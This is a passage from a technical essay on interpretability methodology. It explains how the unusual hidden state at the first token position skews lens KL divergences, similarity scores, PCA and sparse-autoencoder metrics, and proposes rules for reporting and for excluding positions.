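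Even the mean KL divergence can mislead when texts differ in length. In this example, a lens would appear 1.17 bits worse on 8-token prompts than on 128-token documents, although it performs equally well at every position they share. The result also depends on the method of averaging. For one text of each length, averaging the two means gives 2.66 bits, while averaging over all 136 tokens gives 2.15 bits.

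### Similarity scores and covariances are more fragile

Many summaries of hidden states depend on squares or products of their coordinates, so one very long vector can dominate them. For example, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) represented each word by averaging hidden states over the tokens of its input. During debugging, almost any two words, even randomly chosen ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 in models with a causal mask, because a single early position dominated every average. The study therefore excluded position 1 as well as special tokens.

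The norms in the table would produce the same effect. If the long vector at position 1 is identical in two four-token inputs, the averaged vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997 even when the other tokens have nothing in common.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, analysed a measure of how concentrated a text's hidden states are. They stack the states as rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ and compute

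$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j .$$

The entropy $H$ is low when the states lie mostly along one direction. Let $M$ be the squared norm at position 1 and $R$ the sum of the squared norms at all other positions. They prove that

$$p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states align with the first. In the 128-token example, $p_1$ is at least 0.88 even if $\alpha=0$. Their upper bound on the entropy is then 1.4 bits, compared with a possible maximum of 7.

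In six models, the entropy fell at the layers where the start token's norm rose. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's update to the start token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

They interpret the low entropy as a phase in which the model compresses its representations, but one row with a large norm is enough to lower the entropy, whatever happens in the other rows. Their intervention also changed the input to all later layers. Recomputing the entropy without position 1, with the model unchanged, would test compression at the other positions more directly.

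The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers using

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|},$$

which is a cosine similarity that treats each matrix as one long vector. As calculated earlier, an outlier of 3,000 at one position in 2,048 gives its coordinate a variance of about 4,400, compared with about 2.4 for an ordinary coordinate. If different coordinates do not vary together, two layers that share this outlier have a similarity above 0.99 even when their ordinary parts do not overlap at all. A layer with the outlier and a layer without it have a similarity of about 0.05 even when their ordinary parts are identical.

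Principal component analysis finds the directions in which hidden states vary most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia 160M, its share rose from 10 per cent after the first layer to 93 per cent after the fourth. It was still 64 per cent after the last layer, but fell to 6 per cent after the final normalisation, which gives all states similar lengths. A plot of this share by layer mostly shows where the outliers appear and disappear.

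### Sparse autoencoders can look too accurate

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often judge one by the share of variance it explains. Suppose the first principal component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds that component almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan show that

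$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the component}}{\text{reported unexplained share}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

If the first component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance ($w_1=0.97$), the relative error in the rest of the hidden state is about 33 times the reported error. One set of autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

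The outliers also distorted rankings of features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active features helped rebuild the dominant component. The features active at such a token would therefore reveal little about the text.

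To fix this, they subtract the first component before the autoencoder processes the state and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another training run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The language model still received the large values its attention sinks depend on.

### What existing projects do

Developers of autoencoders and interpretability software handle the first position in several ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, collected no hidden states from start, end or padding tokens. It gives no reason where it states this rule. According to Delisle and Tan, the later Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope autoencoders follow the same rule.

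OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead rescaled the states. It used texts of 64 tokens, subtracted the mean of each state's coordinates and scaled every state to a norm of 1. Each position, including the first, therefore contributes 1/64 of the total squared norm, or 1.6 per cent. This works as a remedy for the first position, although the paper's description of the set-up does not present it as one. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the first component was 10.9 times the total error in the original states, but only 1.03 times in the rescaled ones. Rescaling does not recover information about the first token, because the outlier still dominates the direction of that state.

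TransformerLens changes the input itself by adding a start token by default, as described earlier. According to its documentation, heads tend to rest on the first position and then "lose information from the first token", so adding the start token "empirically seems to give better results". The default is off for BLOOM models. For other models trained without a start token, it may produce an input unlike those in the training data.

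The default applies only when a researcher supplies text. If the researcher supplies token numbers, the library adds nothing, so the same passage can have a different token at position 1 depending on which form is used. According to the documentation, researchers should turn the default off when tokenising a fragment of a larger prompt, and leaving it on is the usual cause of off-by-one errors in position.

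### A procedure for reporting

A report should first give the exact tokens that the model received. It should state whether there was a start token, whether a person or the software added it, and whether each text began at the beginning of a document or at an arbitrary point within it. The first token's identity matters as well as its position, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* found that both can produce a sink.

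Reports should also mention padding. Programs often process texts of different lengths together and fill the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the padding is on the left, the first column of the array contains padding instead of the first token for the shorter texts. This may explain Delisle and Tan's results for Gemma 2 2B. With a maximum length of 512 tokens, leaving out the first column did not change the first component's share of 71 per cent, but leaving out special tokens reduced it to 12 per cent.

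The next step is to plot every measure by position before averaging it, including measures of how much a state changes between layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in several Llama models, the sink token's hidden state remained similar even between distant layers, while other tokens' states became more similar to it with depth. They showed no such trend towards the state at position 50. An average over positions would combine these different patterns. Software defaults can encourage such averages. For example, TransformerLens returns a single loss value unless the user asks for the loss of each token.

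Intermediate guesses at position 1 also need simple baselines. For each first token, a researcher can measure the KL divergence from the model's final output to three distributions:

- the intermediate guess
- the overall frequencies of tokens, or unigram baseline
- the frequencies of tokens that follow this first token, or bigram baseline

If the lens's guess is no closer to the final output than the unigram baseline is, there is little evidence that the lens has extracted anything about the first token. Suppose the final output after "Hong" gives "Kong" a probability of 95 per cent and divides the rest according to overall token frequencies. If "Kong" makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens, the divergence for the unigram baseline is about 12 bits. A good bigram baseline would be much closer to the final output.

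The sample should include enough first tokens that make the next token predictable, such as "Hong", because an average over many first tokens can hide these cases. For rare first tokens, a bigram table contains many zeros, which can make the KL divergence infinite. Mixing in a small share of the unigram frequencies avoids this. When position 1 holds a start token, the baseline should be how often each token begins a text, counted in texts prepared the same way as the model's input.

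A baseline cannot separate the effect of missing context from that of the first position's unusual state, so researchers should also test the same token with context added. They could adapt the design Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. That study moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time and kept only words that had occupied all ten positions, so differences between positions could not come from different sets of words. It measured how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction, but the same windows would also work for measuring KL divergence or prediction depth. Researchers should also run each window with a start token, as in the earlier comparison of "Miles" in three settings.

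Finally, the report should give the main results with and without the first positions, and the number of tokens in each calculation, so that readers can tell whether the conclusion depends on excluding those positions. For the 128-token example, it would give a mean KL divergence of 2.08 bits over all positions, 2.00 bits without position 1, and 12 bits at position 1 alone.

### How many positions should be left out?

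Leaving out one position is often enough to deal with the outlier, but not in every model. Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens before and after exclusion:

| Model and input | All positions | Without the first column | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with start token | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
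| Llama 3.1 8B, no start token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, with start token | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no start token | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with a start token, excluding position 1 removes the problem. In Llama without a start token, one direction still dominates after the exclusion, so large outliers must also occur at later positions. These positions probably include full stops and line breaks, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that outliers can develop by a similar mechanism. An exclusion rule that works for a model may therefore fail when its input is tokenised differently.

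The percentages can also hide a partial improvement. In Qwen2.5 7B, leaving out the first column reduces the ratio of the dominant component's variance to the variance in all other directions by about 60 per cent. The component's share of the total variance barely falls because that ratio started at nearly 800.

Another experiment also suggests that Qwen's outliers are not confined to one position. Delisle and Tan replaced each state's value along the first component with the average value for its position. This left the loss of Llama 3.1 8B at 2.60 nats but raised that of Qwen2.5 7B from 2.58 to 4.44. Position was therefore almost enough to determine the part of this value that affected predictions in Llama, but not in Qwen.

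For such models, researchers can exclude states by norm instead of by position. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Qwen models, removed states with extreme norms but did not specify their cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3 8B. At an early and a middle layer, each cutoff removed about 0.8 per cent of states, roughly one per 128-token text, and the first component's share fell from more than 99 per cent to about 3 per cent. At a later layer, the highest cutoff removed nothing, so the share stayed at 75 per cent. Researchers who filter by norm should therefore report the cutoff, the number of states removed at each layer and their positions.

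The effect of short context fades gradually, so no cutoff removes it and there is no natural place to set one. Under the illustrative loss formula used earlier, limited context still adds about 1.1 nats of loss at the first prediction left after excluding 16 positions, and 0.45 nats at token 100. Excluding more positions makes the remaining predictions easier on average.

We suggest reporting each result for at least three sets of positions: all positions, all except position 1, and all except the first 16. If the result changes when position 1 is left out but not when the rest of the first 16 are, the first position's state is the likely cause. If it changes again in the second step, short context or outliers at other positions may be responsible, and the plot by position can help to distinguish them. Some published lenses leave out the first 16 positions, but the number is otherwise arbitrary,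 and short prompts need a much lower one.

### Omitting a position is different from deleting its token

Excluding position 1 can mean two things. A researcher can run the model on the full text and calculate the statistics from position 2 onwards. The later hidden states are then those the model normally produces, including the effects of attention to position 1. Or the researcher can delete the first token and run the model again, which changes the hidden states at all remaining positions.

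If the input is "Miles Davis plays the", omitting position 1 from the statistics removes the prediction that follows "Miles". Deleting "Miles" from the input moves "Davis" to position 1. This does not solve the problem if the model forms a new sink at position 1, as Peng and colleagues found in Llama models. In models that rely on a fixed start token, deleting that token can remove the sink and damage predictions throughout the text, as Barbero and colleagues showed.

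The same distinction applies to individual directions. Subtracting the first principal component from a copy of the hidden states has no effect on the model, but when Delisle and Tan replaced the component with its overall mean inside the running model, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen2.5 7B.

A tool fitted without the unusual states can also cause damage when applied to them. Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 on states below a norm cutoff and replaced the model's states with the autoencoder's reconstructions at all positions. The model's loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 using an autoencoder trained on all states. The two autoencoders had almost the same error on ordinary tokens. Anyone using such a tool should leave unchanged the kinds of states that were missing from its training data.

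### Reasons to keep the first position

Routinely excluding the first token removes a position on which later predictions depend. In Rahimi and colleagues' ten-word windows, the first two positions accounted for more than 25 per cent of the measured importance in early layers of Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, compared with the 20 per cent they would have if importance were divided equally. Their importance declined in deeper layers but did not disappear.

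The high importance of the first positions mostly reflects how the models treat positions, not how much information the first words carried about the next one. The profiles of importance across positions were almost the same for natural and scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99. The measure also estimates importance from gradients, which Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. But a study of how information or attention moves through a model would miss part of the mechanism if it left out the first positions.

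Excluding the first token can also hide a difference that a study sets out to measure. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared standard GPT-2 models with versions from which layer normalisation had been removed. In the standard models, the first token's norm reached about 3,600, nearly ten times the norm at other positions. Without layer normalisation, its norm was similar to the others, a change that would be hidden if the first token were excluded from both models. In a 128-token text, a first token with exactly ten times the norm of every other token supplies 44 per cent of the total squared norm, compared with less than 1 per cent when all norms are equal.

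Some studies examine the opening of a text, such as how a model recognises a news report from its first word or which words it assigns high probability at the start of a document. Others use short prompts, and leaving out the first 16 positions would discard an 8-token prompt entirely. In both cases, the analysis should keep the first position, show its results separately, and compare them only with those of other first tokens or with suitable baselines.
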